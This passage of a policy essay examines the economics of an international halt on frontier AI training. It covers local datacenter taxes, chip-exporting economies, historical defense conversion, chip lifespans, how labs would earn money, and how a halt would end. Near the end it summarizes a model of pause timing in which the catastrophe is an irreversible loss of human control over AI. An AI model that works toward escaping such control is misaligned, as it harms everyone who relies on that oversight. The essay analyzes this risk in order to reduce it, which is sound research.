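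Prince William County's taxes on datacenter buildings may be less secure than they look. The county's *FY2027 Budget* (2026) attributes part of the jump in datacenter assessments to higher construction costs and to the profit that assessors expect a developer to earn. Both would probably fall after a halt. Another 563 megawatts were under construction at the end of 2025, so the county would also lose revenue it was expecting from those projects.

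Louisa County, a newer datacenter site in a rural area farther south, has started relying on the revenue before construction is finished. It has already cut its tax on vehicles and other personal property from $2.43 to $2.07 per $100 of value, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*. That saves the owner of a $20,000 car $72 a year. The county chose a permanent cut over a one-time rebate, so if construction stopped and revenue fell short, supervisors would have to vote to raise the rate again. More prudently, Louisa paid cash for $30 million of building projects this year and has saved much of the cost of a new elementary school. If a campus were left half-built, the county would collect less new tax revenue than it had hoped, but it would not owe a large debt for the school.

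State governments would lose less revenue than local governments if companies bought fewer servers. Virginia exempts datacenter equipment from sales tax, so the state would lose little sales tax, while Loudoun would lose revenue. Sowers reports that opponents think the exemption costs more than datacenters pay in property tax.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea, which supply AI hardware, could suffer more than any American state. Trade figures support Capital Economics' view that a pullback would hurt them more than the United States. In 2025, Taiwan's exports rose by about 35 percent to $641 billion, and its economy grew by more than 8 percent, largely because of AI servers and chips. Roughly three-quarters of those exports were electronic components, computers and communications equipment. South Korea exported about $173 billion of semiconductors in 2025, close to a quarter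 of all its exports. These categories include parts for phones and ordinary computers, so they overstate how much depends on AI.

A training halt could cut American AI spending by $260 billion to $630 billion a year, as estimated earlier, and about three-quarters of such spending goes to imports. If a third of the lost imports would have come from Taiwan, and 40 percent of their value represented work done there, since a Taiwanese server contains American designs and Korean memory, Taiwan would lose roughly $26 billion to $63 billion of output, or 3 to 7 percent of its 2025 GDP. The same halt would directly cost the United States 0.2 to 0.5 percent of GDP. At the upper end, Taiwan's loss would exceed the entire three-year fall in the American defense share of GDP after the Korean War.

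South Korea has a larger and more varied economy, and its memory chips have other buyers. Phone and laptop makers have been paying more because datacenter operators compete for the same factories' output, so they would probably buy more if prices fell. Those sales would keep production lines busy but would not protect earnings. Each 10 percent fall in average chip prices would cut South Korea's exports by about $17 billion at their 2025 level, or nearly 1 percent of its GDP.

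Unlike Loudoun and Los Angeles, both economies have their own currencies and central banks. They can cut interest rates when the Federal Reserve does not, and a weaker currency would help their makers of machinery, cars and ships sell abroad. Taiwan also holds roughly $600 billion of foreign reserves, so it is unlikely to run short of dollars. But neither advantage would quickly create jobs for laid-off chip engineers.

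A treaty could reduce the losses by guaranteeing some orders. Member governments might promise that their companies or public agencies would buy a minimum number of monitored inference chips each year, and pay part of the price if they bought fewer. They could also finance the monitoring equipment that chip factories would need. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for paying producers to comply with a treaty. Its fund for developing countries gave China about $150 million to close its plants, a tiny amount compared with TSMC's 2025 revenue of more than $120 billion.

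No proposal for a halt appears to have put much emphasis on support for chip-exporting economies. The debate has concentrated on how to monitor training and chips. Such support is a practical matter as well as a question of fairness, because chip controls would be very hard to enforce without the cooperation of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Taiwan poses a further difficulty because MIRI envisages a coalition led by the United States and China, and China claims Taiwan as its own territory and opposes its membership in bodies meant for states. Taiwan did join the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and a similar arrangement might give it a say in an agreement that would restrict its largest industry.

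## Can specialized industry be turned to other uses?

A halt would do less harm to Taiwan, Loudoun County and the lenders if someone else wanted the chip plants, servers and buildings. Carmakers adjusted easily in 1945 because they needed only reconversion, a return to their prewar products. A missile maker attempting conversion to civilian work has to choose a new product, learn to make it cheaply and win customers who have never heard of the company. Most government attempts to help with conversion have disappointed.

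In *Measuring Defense Conversion in Russian Industry*, Earle and Komarov propose measuring how well defense conversion works by dividing what an asset adds to output in civilian use by its former military value, judged by what the government had invested in it. A lathe that is just as valuable in a tractor factory has a ratio of one, while a missile test stand that becomes scrap has a ratio near zero. They also distinguish conversion from demilitarization, which is any fall in military output, whether or not civilian output replaces it.

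### What the programs achieved

| Program | Money | Aim | Best measure of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Technology Reinvestment Project, 1993–95 | Nearly $1 billion | Products for both military and civilian buyers | A third of the projects reviewed had reached the market |
| US merger subsidies, from 1993 | $315 million by late 1997 | Fewer and cheaper contractors | Estimated savings of $2.5 billion |
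| European Union's KONVER fund, 1993–97 | ECU 130 million in 1993, then about ECU 500 million | New business in regions that depended on defense | No comparable figure |
| Soviet and Russian conversion, from 1988 | No reliable total | Civilian goods from arms factories | Civilian output flat until 1993, then falling |
| Chinese conversion, from about 1979 | About 14 billion yuan, 1981–95 | Civilian goods from arms factories | Civilian share of output up from 8% to 80% |

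The Technology Reinvestment Project paid up to about half the cost of developing "dual-use" technology, which both the armed forces and civilians might buy. Before the first awards, Schmidt (1993) warned in *The Technology Reinvestment Project* that the program was unlikely to prevent many layoffs. It was too small to offset much of the cut in defense spending. Annual defense outlays were due to fall by $104 billion between 1990 and 1998, adjusted for inflation, more than a hundred times what the project awarded in its whole life.

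The Technology Reinvestment Project's best-known success was Hi-Shear Technology, a California company that made small explosive devices for spacecraft and weapons. Hi-Shear used its award to develop tools for cutting people out of crashed cars, and President Clinton praised it at the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prime Target* (1995). It was soon selling two of the tools. But Hi-Shear found these new customers by giving up some of the expertise that the program was supposed to preserve. Officials had justified the award partly as a way to keep explosives experts in work, yet Cooper (1995) reports in *Technology Reinvestment Project* that Hi-Shear dropped explosives from one of its products because another technology suited it better. The government then cut the project's funding by $254,000.

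SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, summarizes a later review of 112 projects, which found that a third had put a product on the market. The reviewers expected another 61 percent to do so soon. However, the agency that ran the program paid for the review, and a product can be on sale without earning back its cost. A more useful result is that the armed forces adopted 33 percent of the technologies, compared with an estimated 18 percent from ordinary military research. By that measure, the program was decent as research, though not much of a remedy for lost defense work.

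From July 1993 the Pentagon also reimbursed merging contractors for some of the cost of closing plants and laying people off, if it expected to save more than it paid. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) examines seven mergers and finds that they lowered operating costs. Some of the savings would have come anyway. Lockheed credited its merger with Martin Marietta for cutting 1,153 support jobs at one division in 1995, but before the merger it had already forecast a reduction of 849 people there. GAO could not determine how much the mergers had lowered the prices the Pentagon paid. In *Defense Restructuring Costs* (1997), it also could not determine whether the help these companies gave laid-off workers had led to new jobs.

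The European Union's KONVER fund concentrated on regions instead of companies. The EU divided the first year's money among countries by their share of defense workers, so Germany and France received more than half. Regions could spend it on business advice, retraining, cleaning up old bases and tourism. CORDIS's *Community initiative concerning defence conversion (KONVER), 1994-1997* describes plans to evaluate the results but gives no count of jobs or new firms, so the fund's success is hard to judge.

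### Why China did better than Russia

In 1988 the Soviet government began pushing its arms industry to make more consumer goods, and it put the defense ministries in charge of factories that made equipment for food processing and light industry. Within four years the Soviet Union had broken up and weapons orders had collapsed.

Earle and Komarov surveyed Russian manufacturers in July 1994. In a typical defense firm, military production had fallen by about 25 percent since 1990, while civilian production had hardly changed. Only the firms most dependent on weapons had increased their civilian production, and their military production had fallen by three to five times that increase. Earle and Komarov call the total conversion "negligible".

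*No Turning Back* (Gaddy 1996) reports a far steeper fall, with arms output in 1995 barely a ninth of its 1990 level. The two figures probably differ mostly because the sources count different things. Earle and Komarov measured military production by the number of people assigned to it, because prices were too distorted to use. If both figures are roughly right, many factories had lost most of their orders but kept most of their workers.

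Russian defense plants often ran company towns, providing their workers' housing, clinics and schools, so local governments resisted cuts to either jobs or services. By the spring of 1995 the authorities had declared more than 200 defense enterprises and institutes insolvent but had not forced them into bankruptcy. Gaddy mainly objects that the plants kept their buildings and machines even as workers left, so engineers who wanted to start a business could not get the tools. Meanwhile, the plants' refrigerators and washing machines were losing customers to imports.

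American aid didn't change much. The Pentagon began funding Russian conversion projects in 1994, including one in which a cruise missile designer bottled an American cola. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia* (2013) notes that many commentators had judged the effort a failure by the early 2000s and recommends a less centrally managed approach.

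China's figures look much better by comparison. Its official account, *Peaceful Uses for Military Industrial Technologies*, says that the defense industry's civilian output grew by 20 percent a year. If that rate held from 1979 to 1994, civilian output rose about fifteenfold. For its share of the industry's output to rise from 8 to 80 percent, military output must have fallen by about two-thirds, which matches the official claim that China converted two-thirds of its military capacity. But if civilian output had stayed flat, as it did in Russia, the same military cut would have raised the civilian share to only about 21 percent.

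Economic growth was therefore the main reason China's arms factories could switch to civilian goods. They made 60 percent of the country's motorcycles when millions of people could afford one for the first time, much as American carmakers had customers waiting in 1945. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Other Approaches to Civil-Military Integration* (1995) argues that the United States could learn little from this, because Chinese weapons were much less sophisticated and the state controlled almost the whole defense industry. The factories' share of output is also not evidence that they were profitable, since a state factory can make motorcycles at a loss for years.

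### Should governments plan conversion or let firms shrink?

In *Dismantling the Cold War Economy* (1992), Ann Markusen and Joel Yudken argued that decades of military work had isolated contractors from civilian business, so the market alone would waste their skills. They wanted the government to plan for conversion and create demand for these skills in fields such as environmental protection.

Supporters of conversion can fairly say that the United States hardly tried it. Schmidt mentions bills from the late 1970s and 1980s that would have made contractors plan other uses for their plants, but Congress never imposed that requirement. Conversion money arrived when the defense cuts were already well under way, and GAO subtitled its January 1994 report *Defense Conversion* "Slow Start Limits Spending". The Technology Reinvestment Project held only three rounds of awards. By the last round,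 Congress had ordered the project to put military needs first, and some Republicans wanted to abolish it.

Goldman and Kapstein write in *Economic Conversion in Perspective* that attempts to convert individual plants have generally failed in the United States and Western Europe. They add that when the economy isn't growing, governments may keep arms firms going just to preserve jobs. On this view, a contractor should shrink and let its people, buildings and machines go to whoever can use them best. Gaddy agrees. He considers it a success that engineers left Russian arms plants to start businesses, and thinks officials were wrong to resist this.

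The evidence is stronger against converting plants than against planning in general. China is the only case in the table with large-scale conversion, and it had a booming consumer market. But shrinking frees resources only if owners release them, and the Russian plants held on to theirs. Markusen and Yudken were also right to worry about demand, because a converted factory needs customers for its new products.

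### What else can a training cluster do?

AI hardware is easier to turn to other uses than a missile plant, since labs already run inference on the same kinds of chips and have paying customers for it. The chips suit inference well, though not perfectly.

Generating text uses a chip differently from training. To produce each fragment of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations with each one. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second but can read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes. If each parameter takes up two bytes, that allows one operation per byte, so a chip serving a single user would employ only

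(3.35 × 10¹²) ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 1/300

of its computing power. Operators get around this by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. About 300 simultaneous users would keep the chip fully busy, although long conversations also fill up memory and reduce the number it can handle. Newer chips with faster memory do better, but an owner of old training chips can still sell a great deal of inference.

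Using a training cluster to run models would waste part of its network. Chips that are training a model constantly exchange results, so builders connect tens of thousands of them with expensive high-speed links. One copy of a finished model usually runs on far fewer chips, and separate copies exchange little data.

Distance from users would be a problem only for live speech and a few other uses. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip between West Texas and New York takes about 25 milliseconds in a straight line and perhaps 40 along real cable routes. A chatbot often needs several hundred milliseconds to start its reply, and an agent may work for minutes. Reliability could be a bigger problem. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, but customers expect a service to stay up, so some remote campuses would need more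 backup power.

Scientific computing is a much smaller outlet. Weather models and many physics simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI requires. The H100 can do tens of trillions of these operations a second, but Nvidia cut that to little more than one trillion in its 2025 B300 chip to make room for AI arithmetic. Scientists can use such chips for AI methods such as predicting protein structures, and can rewrite some other programs to run on them, but they can't afford to use all the capacity. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the US government built for nuclear weapons research, cost about $600 million, roughly a ninth as much as the computing equipment on one 200-megawatt training campus.

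Ordinary cloud customers mostly want to host websites and databases, which run on general-purpose processors. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, explain that AI datacenters have much denser power supplies, more advanced cooling and faster networks than ordinary datacenters. An AI datacenter could house ordinary servers, but its owner would have to buy them and would have paid for more cooling than they need.

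Inference is therefore the best use for a surplus training chip. If the chip's rent fell by 30 percent, as in the middle case estimated earlier, Earle and Komarov's ratio would be about 0.7, compared with 0.002 for the combat planes sold for scrap at Kingman.

### How long do the chips stay valuable?

Technology companies disagree about how long a server lasts. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was advancing so fast, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that servers last only two or three years, which would mean the companies were overstating their profits. CoreWeave offered contrary evidence that November, reporting that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at a price within 5 percent of the original.

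The evidence from 2026 is also divided. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated in January that a new AI datacenter could pay for itself quickly at current prices and utilization, but listed frequent equipment replacement as a risk if demand weakened. In October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue (cited in MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026, *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*). Public resale prices would help settle the matter, but owners seldom sell large numbers of chips while they can still rent them out.

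Old chips become obsolete mainly because newer ones improve. Li's estimates imply that the capacity added over a year could do about 2.25 times as much agent work as older chips with the same raw computing power, if newer hardware accounts for all of the gain. Customers who run agents would then pay less than half as much for raw computing power on an old chip as on a new one.

An owner should retire a chip when its rent no longer covers electricity and upkeep. Suppose running costs are a fraction *c* of today's rent, a halt leaves a fraction *s* of that rent, and rent then falls by a fraction *d* each year. The remaining life in years is

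ln(*c*/*s*) ÷ ln(1 − *d*).

The table assumes that running costs are 15 percent of today's rent.

| Case | Immediate fall in rent | Later fall per year | Remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | None | 30% | 5.3 years |
| Training halt | 30% | 30% | 4.3 years |
| Halt with chip controls | 30% | 10% | 14.6 years |

On these invented figures, a training halt would age every chip by a year. Chip controls would make old chips worth keeping for so much longer that many would break before becoming obsolete. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and about 59 percent involved the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would have been about 10 percent a year, but most did not, so the true rate was lower.

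Controls would also narrow the resale market, because MIRI's cap on unmonitored chips would force a large owner to sell mainly to other declared datacenters.

### Could the labs live on existing models?

MacCarthy and Klaus think that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They point out that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model when they wrote, had leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. In their view, OpenAI and Anthropic spend so much on training mainly because each fears the other will get ahead, so a slowdown that affected both would let them concentrate on paying customers.

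Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, likewise argues that slower progress would suit the labs' business, though he thinks their concern about safety is sincere. Models have improved faster than people have learned to use them. Much of the recent gain in usefulness also came from the harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Thompson attributes the leap in Anthropic's coding agent in late 2025 more to changes in its harness than to the new model. Labs could keep improving their harnesses during a training halt.

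Anthropic's accounts suggest that such a business could be profitable. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion and its computing cost nearly $10 billion, so an operating loss implies other costs of at least $7 billion. If Anthropic could have handed back every chip it used for frontier training, its quarterly profit would have been at most $6.6 billion if serving customers cost 20 cents per dollar of revenue, or $3.2 billion if it cost 40 cents. Prices could then have fallen by up to 39 percent in the first case, or 19 percent in the second, before the profit disappeared.

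But Anthropic's existing contracts commit it to payments averaging nearly $18 billion a quarter in the year from October 2026. It would therefore need fast growth or concessions from its suppliers even if customers were happy with the models they had.

Customers might not be so loyal either. MacCarthy and Klaus concede that a business built on inference may fail, because companies are limiting employees' use of AI and moving work to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldman Sachs has barred staff who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools. Suppliers have to compete on price when customers can easily replace them, and the harness may offer less protection against that than Thompson once thought. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that the company's harness can switch among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, including open-weight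 ones.

The 11 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some customers may choose a lab because they expect it to have the best model next year, and labs use their largest models to help train the cheaper ones that most people use. Revenue from the cheaper models might therefore fall if the largest ones stopped improving.

Nobody seems to have estimated how much of AI's growth would continue with only better harnesses, fine-tuning and new ways of working. Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks this in a forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, and reports finding no great analysis.

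How much the leading labs could charge for their existing models would depend largely on who else the halt stopped. If it held back only those labs, developers of open-weight models would catch up and drive prices toward the cost of running the chips. A worldwide limit as low as MIRI's would also stop most of those rivals from training a replacement. The leading labs would then own products that nobody could legally reproduce from scratch, and might charge more for them than they do now.

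## What changes if a halt is announced early or is meant to be temporary?

The leading labs could charge more for their existing models only while customers expected nothing better. Lenders, builders and workers would also plan around the dates of a halt. Governments could choose how much warning to give and whether to set an end date, but the choices that are easiest on builders and workers tend to make a halt less effective.

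### Did slower cuts do less harm?

American manufacturers had almost no warning in 1918. By August 1945, officials had been planning contract settlements for nearly two years. They then cancelled most of the work within weeks. After the Cold War, the government published its cuts years ahead. Government Executive's *The Pentagon Squeeze* (1992) describes a budget plan for 1992 to 1997 that would leave the Pentagon's 1996 purchasing power 34 percent below its 1985 peak.

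Defense spending also fell slowly. By fiscal 1992 the defense budget was 24 percent below its peak after inflation, but *The Impact of the Current Defense Build-down*, by Lowenstein and Peach, put actual outlays only 11 percent below their peak. Reischauer (1992), then director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told a Senate committee that budget cuts take several years to fully reduce outlays. Discharging career soldiers could even raise costs at first, because Congress had approved payments for those who left voluntarily.

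Reischauer estimated that each $10 billion cut in outlays could eliminate about 200,000 defense positions, including soldiers and contractors' employees. The decline that Lowenstein and Peach describe began in 1987 and had reached $80 billion a year by 1997, or at least 1.6 million positions at that ratio. Spread over ten years, that is 160,000 positions a year, in an economy that Reischauer said typically added 1.85 million jobs a year. If all the losses had come in a single year, they would have offset nearly all of that year's normal job growth.

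Reischauer also expected total employment to fall only temporarily, and by less than a third of the number of defense positions lost. He thought private investment would eventually rise if the government used the savings to borrow less. By contrast, the statistical model in Ireland and Otrok's *Forecasting the Effects of Reduced Defense Spending* (1992), which projected past relationships forward, showed lower output in both the short run and the long run, even if the savings reduced the federal debt. The strong growth of the late 1990s fits the CBO's view better, but new technology contributed a lot to that growth.

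The slow pace helped the country more than it helped the people who were laid off. A decline that takes ten years nationally can take only three or four in a single county, as it did in Los Angeles. Slower cuts did let more people leave by choice. One CBO analysis limited troop reductions to 110,000 a year so that the services would have to force out few career personnel. But unemployment stayed lowest after 1945, when the cuts were fastest, so speed was not decisive.

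### What would labs and investors do with a warning?

An AI lab that knew training would stop in a year could train as much as possible before then, whereas a defense contractor in 1990 could do little to get around the next year's budget. People often rush to beat a deadline, as Americans did in 1986, when they nearly doubled the capital gains they realized before a higher tax rate took effect the following January.

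Suppose a lab uses 60 percent of its computing for frontier training, split evenly between experiments and final training runs. If it dropped the experiments, it could double the computing for final runs. If its capacity also grew 2.6-fold during the year, the recent worldwide pace, its last runs before the halt could use about five times as much computing as today's. Skipping experiments would waste some of that computing, but the halt might still begin with more capable models than the ones that prompted it, and with less time to test them.

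Governments could keep labs from rushing to train models before a limit takes effect by applying the limit on the day they announce it. They could still phase in the rules on chips and buildings, so that electricians and equipment suppliers get advance warning.

Shareholders would gain little from a delay. If a halt would permanently cut a company's profits by a fraction *f* starting in *T* years, and investors discount future profits at a rate *r*, its shares should fall immediately by about

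*f* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T*.

With *f* at 30 percent and *r* at 8 percent, an immediate halt lowers the price by 30 percent and a halt in two years lowers it by 26 percent. Rumors could have a similar effect. On Bayesian Investor, McCluskey reports selling 1 to 2 percent of some AI holdings each week because debate over a pause might alone hurt their price. In McCluskey's model, a longer pause lowers stocks only slightly more, with the S&P 500 falling 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one.

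Developers would react early too. A large campus usually takes at least a year to build, so nobody would start one for training if the limit was a year away. Notice would mainly protect workers on projects already under way.

### Rearming in 1950

The United States had to reverse its largest demobilization within five years. North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and American defense spending roughly quadrupled as a share of GDP between 1948 and 1953.

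Congress had made some preparations in the *National Industrial Reserve Act of 1948*, which told the Secretary of Defense to keep a nucleus of government-owned plants and a reserve of machine tools, but no more than an emergency would require. The government could sell or lease a plant under a "national security clause", which guaranteed the military could use it again. If no buyer would accept the clause, the secretary could relax it or have another agency maintain the plant. A civilian committee had to review at least once a year whether each property was still worth keeping.

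The Army kept most of its ammunition plants, which hardly anyone else wanted because their buildings stood far apart to contain explosions and chemicals had contaminated many of the sites. But Congress provided too little money for upkeep, and many of the government's remaining plants deteriorated. Vawter (1983), in *Industrial Mobilization*, cites an estimate that spending $10 million a year for five years would have saved $200 million to $300 million in repairs once the Korean War began. The $10 million figure may be too low, since the idle magnesium plant in Nevada alone cost $2.4 million a year to maintain. But even at twice that amount, upkeep would have cost much less than the repairs.

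Machine tools were a bigger problem. The government had sold its surplus tools for about 15 cents on the dollar, and 34 toolmakers closed as they lost business. Vawter reports that by 1951 the industry's capacity was about a third of its level at the start of the Second World War. Bell and Crane (2020) recount in *Korean War Economic Mobilization Is More Relevant to the Current Pandemic* that six months into the Korean War, Life magazine ran "What Mobilization?" with photographs of an empty factory floor. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business's *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952) shows that the problem was still serious two years into the war.

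By January 1953 production had recovered to nearly 1,000 military planes a month, about four times the 1950 rate. To get companies to expand, the government had offered them loans and purchase guarantees and let them deduct the cost of new plants from their taxes over five years. Vawter suspects that the earlier sell-off had made toolmakers wary of expanding again.

The government kept its industrial reserve after the emergency ended. GAO's *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities Costs the Government Millions* (1978) counts 131 government-owned industrial facilities in March 1977 and criticizes the cost of their unused capacity.

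Restarting AI training would be much faster than rearming. Labs would have kept using their chips for inference, so they could move them back to training in days. Expanding chip production might be slower. A chipmaker that had lost billions of dollars of orders would probably want customers to pay before it built another factory.

### A halt that everyone expects to end

If companies expected training to resume in two years, many would keep building, but they would cut chip orders more than construction. On the 200-megawatt campus described earlier, the building and power equipment cost $2.6 billion and last for decades. Leaving them empty would cost about $180 million a year in interest at 7 percent. Chips lose value much faster. If rents for a given chip fell by 30 percent a year, chips bought two years early would lose half their earning power before training resumed, although using them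 for inference would earn some of that back. A temporary halt would therefore hurt Taiwan, where the chips are made, more than it would hurt American electricians.

It would also leave labs with more computing power when the halt ended. Researchers call this a compute overhang and worry that it would make AI progress dangerously fast.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing among customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. In the paper's example, AI that can fully automate software engineering takes 18 months, without regulation, to reach the point where it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Computing quadruples each year, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing used, so research speed doubles each year even before counting the speedup from better AI.

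These assumptions show how much of a pause the lab could make up afterward. The research effort accumulated by month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1, so reaching the end takes 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units. If computing grows by a factor *g* during a pause at the start, the lab then needs

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√*g*) months

to finish. The table applies this to a 12-month pause, after which computing again quadruples each year.

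| Growth in computing during the pause | Months to finish afterward | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 12.0 months |
| 2.6× | 13.1 | 7.1 months |
| 4× | 11.2 | 5.2 months |

In Gan's model, a one-year pause would delay the most capable AI by only about five months if companies kept building at full speed. Gan assumes the growth in computing, so the model can't be used to predict whether companies would pay for that growth.

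Faster progress can reduce danger in Gan's model. Some of the danger comes from each month a lab spends operating a powerful AI system, and some from each step to a stronger one. Catching up after a pause shortens the time labs spend with the most dangerous systems. An early 12-month pause therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control, by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises that probability. But Gan assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from new steps. If it more than doubles that danger, an early pause could also make catastrophe more likely.

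Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In the example, meeting the ceiling requires safety research to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings. If all computing goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

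One way to keep both is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then repeat the original path of development. Because computing has quadrupled, the lab needs only 12.5 percent of it for capability research, instead of 50 percent, and can use the rest for safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 2 percent, or to 8 percent if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent.

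Customers get no service for 30 months, so the lab would have no revenue to pay for the computing. In a milder version, with 7.5 months of pure safety research, customers lose only 4.1 percent of the value of five years of service, but they still lose about half the value of the first two years, when the lab's bills would be coming due.

### Setting the conditions for ending a halt

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on weapons, warships and the environment. None of them lists specific conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules instead deal with countries that want to leave.

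A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safe. Developers could also prepare for it, and lobbyists would know when to press their case. Shipbuilders prepared for the interwar limits on battleships to expire at the end of 1936, and Britain began building two new battleships the next day.

Ending the halt only when experts judge the risk low enough would tie its length more closely to safety. But countries may disagree about the evidence, and companies would work to meet the letter of any test. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organization to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

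A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier datacenter so far took about that long. The short notice period is meant to let members stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that starts building. But if the United States or China could leave that quickly, companies would have a reason to keep spare computing capacity ready throughout the halt.

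Finke expects governments to raise the training limit in steps, which would make stockpiling chips less rewarding. If they raised MIRI's limit tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations, about 10,000 H100s could complete the largest legal run in a month. Meta used more chips than that for Llama 3, so a developer would gain little from keeping a new data center campus ready.

### Who would press to end a halt?

Congress often treated defense as a jobs program, although Reischauer, paraphrasing Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, reminded senators that it was not one. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush tried to stop building Seawolf submarines after the first. Congress paid for a second, and the Navy eventually got a third, partly to keep a Connecticut shipyard in business.

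Military bases were even harder to cut. In 1977 Congress required studies and notice before bases could be closed, and the Pentagon closed no major base for the next decade. Most members might have accepted a smaller military, but each had good reason to protect a base at home and to trade votes with colleagues doing the same.

In 1988 Congress found a way around this. It let an independent commission choose the bases, and a 1990 law refined the procedure:

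1. The Pentagon proposed a list, using published criteria.
2. The commission held hearings and could change the list.
3. The president had to accept or reject the whole list, and could send it back once for revision.
4. The closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

Members could vote against the closure list to please their voters, knowing that it would probably take effect anyway. Those with no base on the list had little reason to help block it, and nobody could trade votes to remove a single base. Four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases. When some members tried to block the 2005 list, the House rejected the attempt by 324 to 85. Closures remained unpopular, however, and Congress later refused repeated requests for another round.

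This would not work as well for a halt itself. Each base town had its own base to lose, so a list could separate the towns that lost from everyone else. A single training limit would hurt labs, chipmakers, lenders, datacenter counties and millions of shareholders, and they could all campaign against the same law. Each new Congress could also repeal a halt, while a closed base is hard to reopen. McCluskey expects the economic damage to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause, and expects voters worried about their jobs to oppose weakening it.

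The procedure might be more useful for exemptions. One lab might ask to train a larger medical model, while a state might want chips for its half-built campus. If Congress considered these requests separately, it could approve enough of them to undermine the halt. A commission could instead put the justified exemptions into one package for a single vote. An American vote would not bind China, though, so the two countries would first have to agree on how many exemptions each could grant.

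Some companies might come to prefer the halt. Labs with models that nobody could legally reproduce would profit from keeping competitors out, and so would owners of scarce chips. Finke warns that such groups might spend money to preserve an agreement even after AI development had become safe.
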